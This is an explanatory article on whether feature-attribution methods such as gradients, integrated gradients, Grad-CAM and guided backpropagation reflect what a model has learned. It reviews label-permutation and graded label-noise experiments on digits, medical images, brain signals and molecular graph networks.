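# Do explanations track model performance? Testing attribution methods by perturbing training labels and data

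## What attribution methods compute and how damaged training data can test them

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input (a pixel of an image, an atom of a molecule, a moment of a heart recording) a score for its influence on the output. The scores for one input make up an attribution map. For images, people usually draw this map as a heatmap over the picture, which many papers call a saliency map.

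Most of the methods discussed here date from the 2010s, when neural networks spread into practical use. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. A network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it classified a particular X-ray as "pneumonia". With a heatmap, a doctor or developer can instead check whether the bright patch lies on the lung or on a hospital stamp in the corner.

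A map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to its output.

There is usually no correct heatmap to compare with. A person can draw a box around the butterfly in a photograph, but the model may also use the leaf it sits on, in which case a map that stays inside the box misrepresents the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has one unknown score for each part of the input, while the model supplies only one output, so infinitely many maps fit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*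 that every experimental test they could think of failed to separate three sources of a bad map: unnatural test inputs, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

Damaging the training data partly gets around this. By shuffling some of the labels before training, an experimenter can control how much the model can learn and measure how much worse it performs. The open question is how the attribution maps change as a result.

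### How each method turns a model into a map

Write f(x) for the score that the model gives to the class under study, and xᵢ for the i-th part of the input x. The simplest map is the gradient, which gives part i the score

∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if xᵢ changed by a tiny amount. It takes one backward pass through the network to compute. Its best-known weakness is saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, and the only input is responsible for all of that increase. But by x = 1 the curve has flattened to a slope of 0.034, so the gradient map makes the input look almost irrelevant.

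Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the part:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, this score is exactly the term that the part adds to the output. A part with the value zero always gets the score zero, which matters for testing because a white digit on a black background then produces a digit-shaped map whatever the slopes are.

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a whole path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to stand for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. IG then moves in a straight line from x′ to x:

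IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

A small example from Sarpong and Commey makes the formula concrete. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The path runs through the points (α, α). The slope of f in x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the path, so

IG₁ = (1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

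and by symmetry IG₂ = 1/2 as well. The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Gradient times input would have given each part a score of 1, a total of 2, for an output that only rose by 1.

IG's attributions always add up to the change in output from baseline to input, as they do in the example. At every small step along the path, the output changes by the sum, over all parts of the input, of slope times distance moved. IG adds up these changes separately for each part, so the totals for all parts together equal the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

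Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. If we move the baseline in the example to (1, 0), x₁ does not change along the path and gets 0, while x₂ has a slope of 1 throughout and gets 1. The scores still add up, since f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1, but the map is now different for the same model and input. Different rules can also give different scores for the same baseline. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the whole score to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik rule, which comes from economics and averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, concede that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective". Completeness follows from the IG formula, so it holds just as exactly for a network that has learned nothing useful. It therefore does not show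 whether IG maps get worse when the model does.

SmoothGrad tackles a different complaint, that gradient maps of images look like static. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps:

(1/N) · Σₙ E(x + gₙ)

Here E is any attribution method, often the plain gradient, and each gₙ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Two versions of this method share the same name. Adebayo and colleagues average the signed scores, so positive and negative slopes cancel. The formula in Sarpong and Commey takes absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative slopes add up. When applied to the gradient, the signed version equals the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, apart from sampling error, but the absolute version is not the gradient of any such model.

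Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most of these networks contain units called ReLUs, which let a positive number z through and turn a negative one into zero. Computing a gradient means sending a signal R backwards through each of them:

ordinary gradient: pass R on if z > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Dropping the negative signals gives crisp pictures, but the result is no longer the model's gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that it also cannot reveal the parts of an input that count against a class. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an edge detector's output and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it.

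Class activation mapping (CAM) works near the output end of an image network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each of them a small grid in which Aₖ(p) is the strength of some learned pattern at position p. In one family of networks the class score is just a weighted sum of the averages of these grids over their Z positions:

f = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σₚ Aₖ(p)

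Swap the order of the two sums and every position gets a contribution of its own, which is the map:

CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p)

The catch is that CAM needs a network with this particular ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by using slopes in place of the weights wₖ:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p) )

The final ReLU keeps only the positions that contribute positively to the class score. Where CAM is possible, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM except for the ReLU. Both maps are coarse. For VGG, a standard image network, the Grad-CAM map is a 14 by 14 grid, which the user then enlarges to fit the image.

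In 2020 Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted these methods to networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. CAM translates directly, since an atom's score is the weighted sum of its own activations in the last layer. Their Grad-CAM multiplies activations by slopes but omits the averaging over positions and the final ReLU. One variant uses the last layer, and another averages over all layers. For IG, they used a "null graph" as the baseline, which is the same molecule with every atom and bond marked as unspecified. They also added null graphs with random labels to the training data so that the model would treat the baseline as neutral. Results for "Grad-CAM" and "IG" on molecules therefore apply to close variants of the image methods, and the IG results also come from models that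 had this extra training.

### What a test can ask about a map

Tests on damaged data address three separate questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The label permutation test of Adebayo and colleagues checks whether attribution maps change when the model changes. It compares maps from a model trained on true labels with maps from one trained on randomly permuted labels. This requires a measure of how similar two maps are, but no knowledge of the correct map. One common measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the scores in the two maps and runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Another is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 when they are identical.

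Whether two attribution maps count as similar can depend on how they are compared. If the maps differ only in that every score has the opposite sign, their Spearman correlation is −1 with the signs kept and 1 with absolute values, which many heatmaps use.

If the map hardly changes under such a test, it cannot explain what the model learned from the labels. A change is much weaker evidence that the map does explain this, because a program that outputs random scores also produces a new map every time.

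Checking whether an attribution map matches a known answer requires a task with a ground-truth attribution, meaning that the parts that determine the label are known by construction. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used molecules. If the label is "contains a benzene ring", the relevant atoms are those in the ring, and a program can find them. They scored the match using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant atom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and random scores achieve 0.5.

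This attribution accuracy assumes that the model uses the ring, which determines the label, but a model might get the label right by using something that tends to occur together with the ring. To reduce this risk, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues balanced the data for labels that depend on two chemical groups. They included equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither, which makes accidental cues rarer. They also compared attribution accuracy only among the best tenth of their models, all with a predictive performance above 95%. That makes it likely that the models used the right atoms, but does not prove it. For a badly damaged model, this assumption fails, and a map that misses the ring may correctly describe a model that ignores it.

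To test whether attribution accuracy rises and falls with a model's predictive performance, the experimenter trains a series of models on increasingly damaged data and measures both quantities for each model. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call the agreement between the two PARC and compute it as Kendall's tau. This is the share of all model pairs in which the model with better predictive performance also has higher attribution accuracy, minus the share in which it has lower attribution accuracy.

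Suppose four models have performances of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and their maps have accuracies of 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Of the six pairs of models, five agree in order and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A method whose maps found the ring equally well in every model, broken or not, would show no such relation, even if its maps looked good. This is intended, because such a method would find rings regardless of what the model does. But tau uses only the order, so maps whose accuracy rose with every increase in model performance, but only from 0.50 to 0.53, would score 1 and be nearly useless to a chemist. PARC therefore needs to be read together with attribution accuracy.

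### From disturbed labels to wrong labels

"Fifty per cent label noise" can mean different amounts of damage. Adebayo and colleagues permuted all the training labels. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues selected a share of the training set, from 0% to 100%, and shuffled the labels within it. Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023), in *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, selected a share of the training graphs and replaced each label with that of a different class. Comparing the three requires the flip rate, which is the share of training labels that are wrong afterwards.

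In a task with two equally common classes, a shuffled label is in effect a random draw, so it is still correct half the time. Shuffling a fraction q of the labels therefore makes about q/2 of them wrong. A replaced label is always wrong, so the flip rate equals the fraction replaced.

| Share of labels disturbed | Flip rate after shuffling | Flip rate after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
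| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

With a flip rate of r, the correlation between the given labels and the true ones is 1 − 2r. At 50% the correlation is zero, so the labels carry no information about the inputs and a network can only memorise them. Shuffling all the labels brings the correlation down to zero but not below it. Replacement reaches zero when half the labels have been replaced. Beyond 50% the correlation grows again with its sign reversed, until at 100% the labels are as informative as the originals, with the class names swapped.

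The accuracies in Zhong and colleagues follow this pattern closely. In one of their synthetic tasks, the network must tell which of two small shapes is attached to a graph. Its accuracy on test graphs, whose labels were left unchanged, was 98.0% after clean training, 57.5% with half the training labels replaced, and 1.0% with all of them replaced. A two-class model that is right 1% of the time has learned to tell the shapes apart almost perfectly but swaps their labels. On MUTAG, a set of real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, accuracy fell from 81.8% with clean labels to 18.9% with all labels replaced, close to the 18.2% that exactly reversed predictions would give. A working attribution method should therefore still give good explanations at "100% noise" of this kind, even though the low accuracy makes the model look ruined.

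The conversion changes when there are more classes or their sizes are unequal. With K equally common classes, shuffling a fraction q of the labels makes q · (1 − 1/K) of them wrong, so a full shuffle of ten digits makes 90% wrong. With two classes in a ratio of nine to one, a full shuffle makes only 18% of the labels wrong, because most of them swap places with a label of the same class. That shuffle still removes all the signal, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the class balance.

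### Competing meanings of faithfulness

All these tests aim to measure what the literature calls faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The definition is rarely disputed, but the ways of measuring it are. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas in use and shows that papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity.

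Sarpong and Commey list several inequivalent ways to turn faithfulness into a number or a criterion. One family removes the parts with the highest scores and records how far the output falls. Zhong and colleagues use a measure of this sort, fidelity+, which averages over the test graphs

f(G) − f(G without the marked parts)

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact graph G. Another approach checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which IG achieves by construction and CAM in general does not. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, for their part, use "faithfulness" for what PARC measures, which involves neither removing parts nor adding up scores.

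Such measures can disagree about which of two maps is better, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They built a model with four on/off inputs and an output of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with exactly those scores is perfect by infidelity, the squared error between the changes that the scores predict and the changes that occur. Its top two inputs are the first and second, and switching both off lowers the output by 14. Switching off the third and fourth together lowers it by 19, because each can largely replace the other. A map that marks those two is therefore better by comprehensiveness, the fall in output when the marked inputs are switched off. Yet another map is better by sufficiency, which measures how much of the output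 remains when only the marked inputs stay on.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice among such measures depends on what a particular explanation is meant to show. Their framework covers measures computed by querying one fixed model, so it does not cover PARC, which compares a series of models. A statement that IG or CAM is "more faithful" is incomplete without the measure used, and a method with a high PARC does not necessarily have a high fidelity+.

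## Experiments that permute every training label

The simplest way to damage training data is to shuffle all the labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations matched those of a model trained on the real diagnoses, the explanations would not depend on how scans relate to diagnoses. In 2018 they ran this test on two much simpler datasets, MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format.

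The experiments used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. After training on the true labels, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and the perceptron classified 98.7% correctly.

For the label permutation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a second network of the same design until it gave the permuted label for more than 95% of the training images. The network could only reach this accuracy by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The high training accuracy matters because a network that stopped early would have learned hardly anything, and its maps might differ from the original network's for that reason alone. The memorising network fits its labels closely, as the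 original does, but has not learned what a digit such as 3 looks like.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave both networks the same test images and used each attribution method to produce one map per network. They compared the two maps by eye and by Spearman correlation, once keeping the signs of the scores and once using their absolute values. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper's well-known series of fading bird pictures comes from a separate test, in which they randomised the network's weights.

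Gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) read the signed rank correlation for Grad-CAM as almost zero, the clearest pass of all the methods.

Guided backpropagation did worse. Its maps changed somewhat after training on permuted labels, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible. For a handwritten 0, the method gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize a 0. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test.

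With integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network was trained on random labels. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is exactly zero, but it also appeared on Fashion-MNIST.

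### Why the digit stays visible in integrated gradients

A linear model is enough to show where the shape comes from. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , with one weight per pixel. The slope of f in pixel i is wᵢ everywhere, so the integral in the IG formula is simply wᵢ:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Adebayo and colleagues also do this calculation, but their printed version has an extra α inside the integral, which halves the result. The α is a mistake, because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere along the path. The halved scores would add up to only half the change in output, which would violate completeness. Their argument still holds, because a constant factor changes neither the picture nor the ranking of the pixels.

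The formula gives a score of zero to every pixel that equals the baseline, whatever its weight. This also holds for deep networks, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is outside the integral in the general formula. With a black baseline, every background pixel in an MNIST image therefore gets zero in every map from every network.

Consider an image with eight pixels, four black and four white, and two linear models with unrelated weights. The baseline is black.

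| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of model A | 2 | 3 | −5 | −8 | 6 | −4 | 1 | −7 |
| Weights of model B | −1 | 6 | −4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | −8 | −5 |
| IG map of model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 1 | −7 |
| IG map of model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −8 | −5 |

The gradient maps are the weights themselves. Their Spearman correlation is 0.02, both with signs and with absolute values, so the plain gradient passes. The IG maps have a correlation of exactly 0 with signs, but of 0.81 with absolute values. (The scores of model A add up to −4, which is the change in its output from the black image to this one. With the extra factor of one half they would add up to −2.)

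The rank correlation of 0.81 comes entirely from the background. In both maps, the four black pixels tie for the lowest rank, and the four white pixels rank above them. Among the white pixels alone, the absolute scores have a rank correlation of −0.4, so the two models differ in which of these pixels matter most.

The problem grows with the share of background. Suppose a fraction q of the pixels in a large image equals the baseline, and the others are equally bright. For two linear models with unrelated random weights, the expected rank correlation of the absolute IG scores is about

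3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 for a typical MNIST digit, where roughly four fifths are black. The signed correlation averages zero in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues found the same thing by experiment when they multiplied a fixed image by pairs of random vectors instead of by real gradients. The structure of the input dominated the result, especially for sparse images.

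This also affects what counts as a high correlation. As a baseline for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of ImageNet photographs with masks of pure noise. For IG with absolute values, the average correlation was 0.0006. This is the wrong baseline for a digit, because pure noise has no black background. A fairer comparison would multiply the noise by the digit first, and the calculation above shows that the correlation could then be close to 1 without any contribution from the networks.

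### Why authors disagree about integrated gradients

Adebayo and colleagues report that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They put IG in neither group, because its pictures stay similar even though its signed ranks change. Later authors have often simplified this result. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes IG as invariant to label randomisation, which is too strong because the signs change. Mucsányi and colleagues count only gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM as passing this test, and exclude IG because the 0 is still visible in its map.

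Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite verdict in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. They trained one on pictures of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box coordinates until it reached a mean average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 80% on the training data. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained detector. Every method passed, including IG and guided backpropagation. However, they judged the results by eye and counted a change in texture or intensity as a change in the map. For some objects those were the only differences, so it is hard to see how a method could fail under such a lenient criterion.

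Part of the disagreement is about which features of a map matter. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1 before displaying it. They acknowledge that this hides the sum of the scores, but argue that the sum would not affect how people perceive the picture. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper from Adebayo's group, printed the sum of the raw IG scores under each map in a figure on randomised weights. The sum approximates the difference between the class scores for the digit and for a black image. Two maps with the same outline can therefore account for very different outputs, which rescaled heatmaps do not show.

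Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the test conflicts with completeness, the property many people choose IG for. IG divides up the difference in output between a black image and the digit. A black pixel cannot have contributed to that difference, even if the output's slope with respect to that pixel is steep, so its score should be zero for any network.

A faithful map could well lie on the digit's strokes both before and after the labels are permuted, although Mucsányi and colleagues expect a network that memorises permuted labels to produce maps without information. To memorise that one particular image has the label 7, a network has to tell it apart from the other images, and MNIST images differ only in their strokes. The permutation should change which strokes count for or against a label, and the signed IG scores do change in that respect.

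Whether integrated gradients (IG) passes the test depends mostly on how its scores are compared. It passes with signed scores, but with absolute scores on a sparse image it can fail for any network. Users therefore can't infer anything about what the network has learned from the outline of an object in an unsigned IG heatmap.

### Edges without any learning

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so such multiplication cannot explain why its maps are digit-shaped. The maps also resemble the output of an edge detector, and Adebayo and colleagues attribute some of this resemblance to the networks' convolutional design.

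They analyse a network with a single small filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The same thing happens in one dimension, where it is easy to check by hand. Take this row of pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5

Let each unit compute 2 · left − 3 · centre + 2 · right. In the flat parts the result is positive (1 or 5), so the ReLU lets it through. At the first bright pixel the result is 2 − 15 + 10 = −3, and the ReLU switches that unit off. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights through which active units see it. In a flat part this is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Near the edge, one unit is missing from the sum, and the gradient map becomes (ignoring the ends of the row)

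1 1 1 −1 4 −1 1 1

The map marks the edge even though this filter was never trained. The same argument applies in two dimensions. The pattern of active and inactive units around a pixel determines its gradient, and this pattern is constant in uniform regions but different at edges. Adebayo and colleagues cautiously suggest that a similar principle may hold for deeper networks.

They also multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which blanks out everything except the edges, and computed attribution maps for the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like the maps of the full photograph. This similarity creates a risk of confirmation bias, because the edges of a bird tend to lie in the regions people expect a bird classifier to use.

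The calculation does not fully explain the failure, because it also applies to the plain gradient, which passed the label permutation test in deeper networks. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Nie, Zhang and Patel that guided backpropagation, under certain conditions, partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. A method that reconstructs the image will show the digit regardless of which labels the network learned.

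### Later tests on medical images and brain signals

Three studies from 2023 applied the test to medical data and neuroscience, where a misleading heatmap could do harm. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) used functional MRI, which records brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used simulated EEG, which records electrical brain activity from the scalp.

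Their verdicts conflict, both with each other and with the original results:

| Method | Digits and clothing (Adebayo and colleagues) | Glaucoma (Sigut and colleagues) | Functional MRI (Thomas and colleagues) | Simulated EEG (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | pass | fail | not tested |
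| Gradient times input | mixed | not tested | fail | pass |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | not tested alone | pass |

Each study had its own definition of a pass, and much of the disagreement can be traced to these definitions.

Sigut and colleagues trained 20 networks, five for each of four standard designs, on 739 photographs of healthy and diseased eyes. For the label test, they retrained every network after changing the labels of half the training samples. Because the two classes were nearly equal in size, this removed all the information about the disease from the labels.

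Sigut and colleagues compared the maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. They used the six sectors into which doctors divide the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and added the background as a seventh region. For each map, they took the pixels that scored at least 75% of the maximum and calculated the share that fell in each region. With 148 test images, this gave 1,036 values per network. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the values before and after retraining.

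Guided backpropagation and Score-CAM stood out among the nine methods. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the class score the network then gives. In two of the four network designs, ResNet50 and Xception, both methods had median correlations close to or above 0.5, and guided backpropagation reached as much as 0.75. Sigut and colleagues dropped both from the rest of their study, although all nine methods had passed the test that randomised the weights instead of the labels.

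In the same paper, Sigut and colleagues measured how well the maps agree between networks of the same design that had all learned from correct labels but from slightly different selections of the images. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.25, so two good networks can produce maps that have little in common. This makes the passes less impressive, because a low correlation after mislabelling might reflect this general instability more than the labels. The agreement between good networks was higher for ResNet50 and Xception, the two designs in which guided backpropagation and Score-CAM failed. All the original networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs. If the retrained networks started from the same weights, this could have kept some of the maps similar.

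Thomas and colleagues trained networks on three sets of brain scans to identify, for example, whether a person was moving a hand, a foot or the tongue. With correct labels, the networks reached average test accuracies of 89.3%, 96.2% and 77.8%. They then trained networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 passes through the data, instead of the normal limit of 100. Training accuracy rose to 94.9%, 76.0% and 84.0%, while accuracy on held-out scans stayed near chance at 55.3%, 22.5% and 17.5%. The networks therefore memorised the shuffled labels less completely than in the digit experiment, especially in the second dataset.

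The experiments measured similarity by mutual information, which is how much one map reveals about another, whatever the relationship between them. This matters for methods that multiply by the input. A map and its exact negative have the highest possible mutual information, so changes of sign do not necessarily count as changes. Mutual information also reflects the similarity between two maps that are both faint where the input is near the baseline and strong elsewhere. The linear calculation suggests that IG and gradient times input should do badly under such a measure, and they did.

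The "fails" in this study are also relative, because Thomas and colleagues compared the other methods with DeepLift, which traces the difference in output between an input and a baseline back through the network layer by layer. A method passed if its maps were clearly less similar across the two networks than DeepLift's maps were. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP all passed. DeepLift SHAP averages DeepLift maps over many baselines taken from real data (50 in this study). It may have passed because, with many different baselines, no fixed part of the scan gets a score near zero every time.

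A removal test on the same networks gave nearly the opposite ranking. Thomas and colleagues set more and more of the highest-scoring voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a brain scan) to zero until the network's accuracy fell to chance. An earlier fall means that the method better identified what the network relies on. IG, gradient times input, DeepLift and DeepLift SHAP did well, while the gradient, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worse. Only DeepLift SHAP did well on both tests. Thomas and colleagues recommend it for understanding a network's decisions, but still suggest IG where DeepLift is difficult to implement, despite IG's result on permuted labels.

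The EEG study has an advantage over the other two because Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated their data and so knew where the signal was. Each recording lasted one second, covered 62 electrodes and mixed the signal with noise at one of five strengths. In one task, the network had to recognise a short deflection by its timing, direction and source in the brain. In another, it had to tell four frequency bands apart, and in a third, it had to decide whether the signal came from the left or right half of the brain. With the weakest noise, accuracy was at least 98% in all three tasks. With the strongest, it fell to 73.7%, 42.0% and 71.7%, against chance levels of 25%, 25% and 50%.

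The EEG study compared 12 methods before and after "randomizing the labels", using the structural similarity index and the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two sets of scores is to a straight line. Gradient times input did well, as did DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. The result for gradient times input is consistent with the linear calculation. An EEG recording is noisy at every moment, so it has no large background of exact zeros, and Pearson correlation takes the signs of individual scores into account.

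It is more surprising that the plain gradient failed, since it passed in the other studies. Its maps before and after the randomisation were so similar that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal advise caution with this method, which was the most common in the EEG papers they reviewed. But they do not state that they retrained the networks on the shuffled labels, and they describe the test as a check on whether maps are specific to a class. They may have kept the same trained network and computed maps for a randomly chosen class. A failure would then mean that the gradient maps for different classes look alike within one network, which is a different defect from being insensitive to the training labels.

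### What follows from a failure and from a pass

A method that genuinely fails this test is unsuitable for tasks such as learning how inputs relate to labels, debugging the model or finding odd cases in the data. Adebayo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks of this kind. A map that doesn't depend on the labels may still reflect the network's design or the outlines in an image, which could be enough for some purposes.

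The word "real" matters because of the IG result. Before rejecting a method, an experimenter needs to know how similar two maps would be if they shared nothing except the input. Otherwise, a high correlation may only show that both maps were computed for the same input.

Passing the test shows only that the map changed. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative. This limit is easy to overlook when the result is reported as a score. In its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the test under data randomisation and says that a strong method should give low similarity between the two sets of maps. A random-attribution control would be hard to beat by that standard, because its maps would also have low similarity.

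Grad-CAM in the EEG study is the clearest case of a real method that passes the label test and still gives poor explanations. It was among the most robust methods under label randomisation in all three tasks. But when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured how much of each map's total score fell inside the true signal, Grad-CAM was one of the worst methods for locating the deflection in time. Only its variant GradCAM++ did worse, by a small margin, and it had also failed the label test.

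The reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse, because they come from the last convolutional layer. In this network, four pooling steps each halve the resolution in time, so one position in the last layer stands for 16 samples, or 64 milliseconds. The shortest deflection was only about 50 milliseconds wide. Each position also responds to at least half a second of the recording. The map can therefore depend strongly on what the network has learned and still be far too blurred to show when the signal occurred.

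For location on the scalp, however, Grad-CAM was among the most accurate methods when noise was moderate, though its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods when noise became very strong. Its result on the label test did not reveal this spatial strength or its weakness in time.

Plain gradients have a similar problem on images. Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which every picture consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a digit that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern. The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient also marks the place where the digit appears in other pictures of the dataset. A gradient map can therefore change completely when the labels change, as it did on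 MNIST, and still highlight a part of the image that is irrelevant to the correct answer.

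## Experiments that add label noise in steps and score maps against a known answer

Fully shuffling the labels gives only two networks to compare, one that learned the task and one that only memorised. It doesn't test intermediate levels of label noise, and without a known answer we can't tell which network's map is better. In 2020 Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues addressed both problems in experiments on molecules. They corrupted the training labels in steps, trained new networks at each step, and scored every map against the correct atoms, which a program had marked in advance.

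### Networks that read molecules

A graph neural network (GNN) first gives each atom in a molecule a list of numbers that encodes only the atom's type. It then runs several rounds of message passing, each of which updates every atom's numbers using those of its direct neighbours. In a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen, information about the oxygen reaches the first carbon in the second round. Opposite atoms in a benzene ring are three bonds apart, so after three rounds every atom in the ring has received information from all the others. A readout step then combines the atoms' numbers into one prediction for the molecule.

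Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested four designs, which differ in what goes into the messages. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), messages depend only on the atoms. A message passing neural network (MPNN) also uses a learned representation of the bonds, and a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each atom should give to each neighbour. Graph Nets, the most complex of the four, adds a vector for the molecule as a whole. This vector complicates attribution because the network can store information in it, such as the presence of a ring, that is then no longer tied to any atom. The study did not compute attributions for this vector.

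Molecules suit this kind of test because experimenters can write the labelling rule. In the simplest task, benzene, the ground-truth attribution is the ring's six carbon atoms. Other tasks require a combination of chemical groups, such as fluoride and carbonyl, or amine, ether and benzene. The molecules come from a database of drug-like compounds, so the graphs are realistic even though the labels are artificial.

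Another task is a regression in which the network predicts how a substance divides between water and octanol. The labels come from the Crippen model, which adds up a fixed weight for each type of atom, so the correct map is the list of those weights. In three further tasks, the network identifies the role of single nodes in artificial graphs with small shapes attached.

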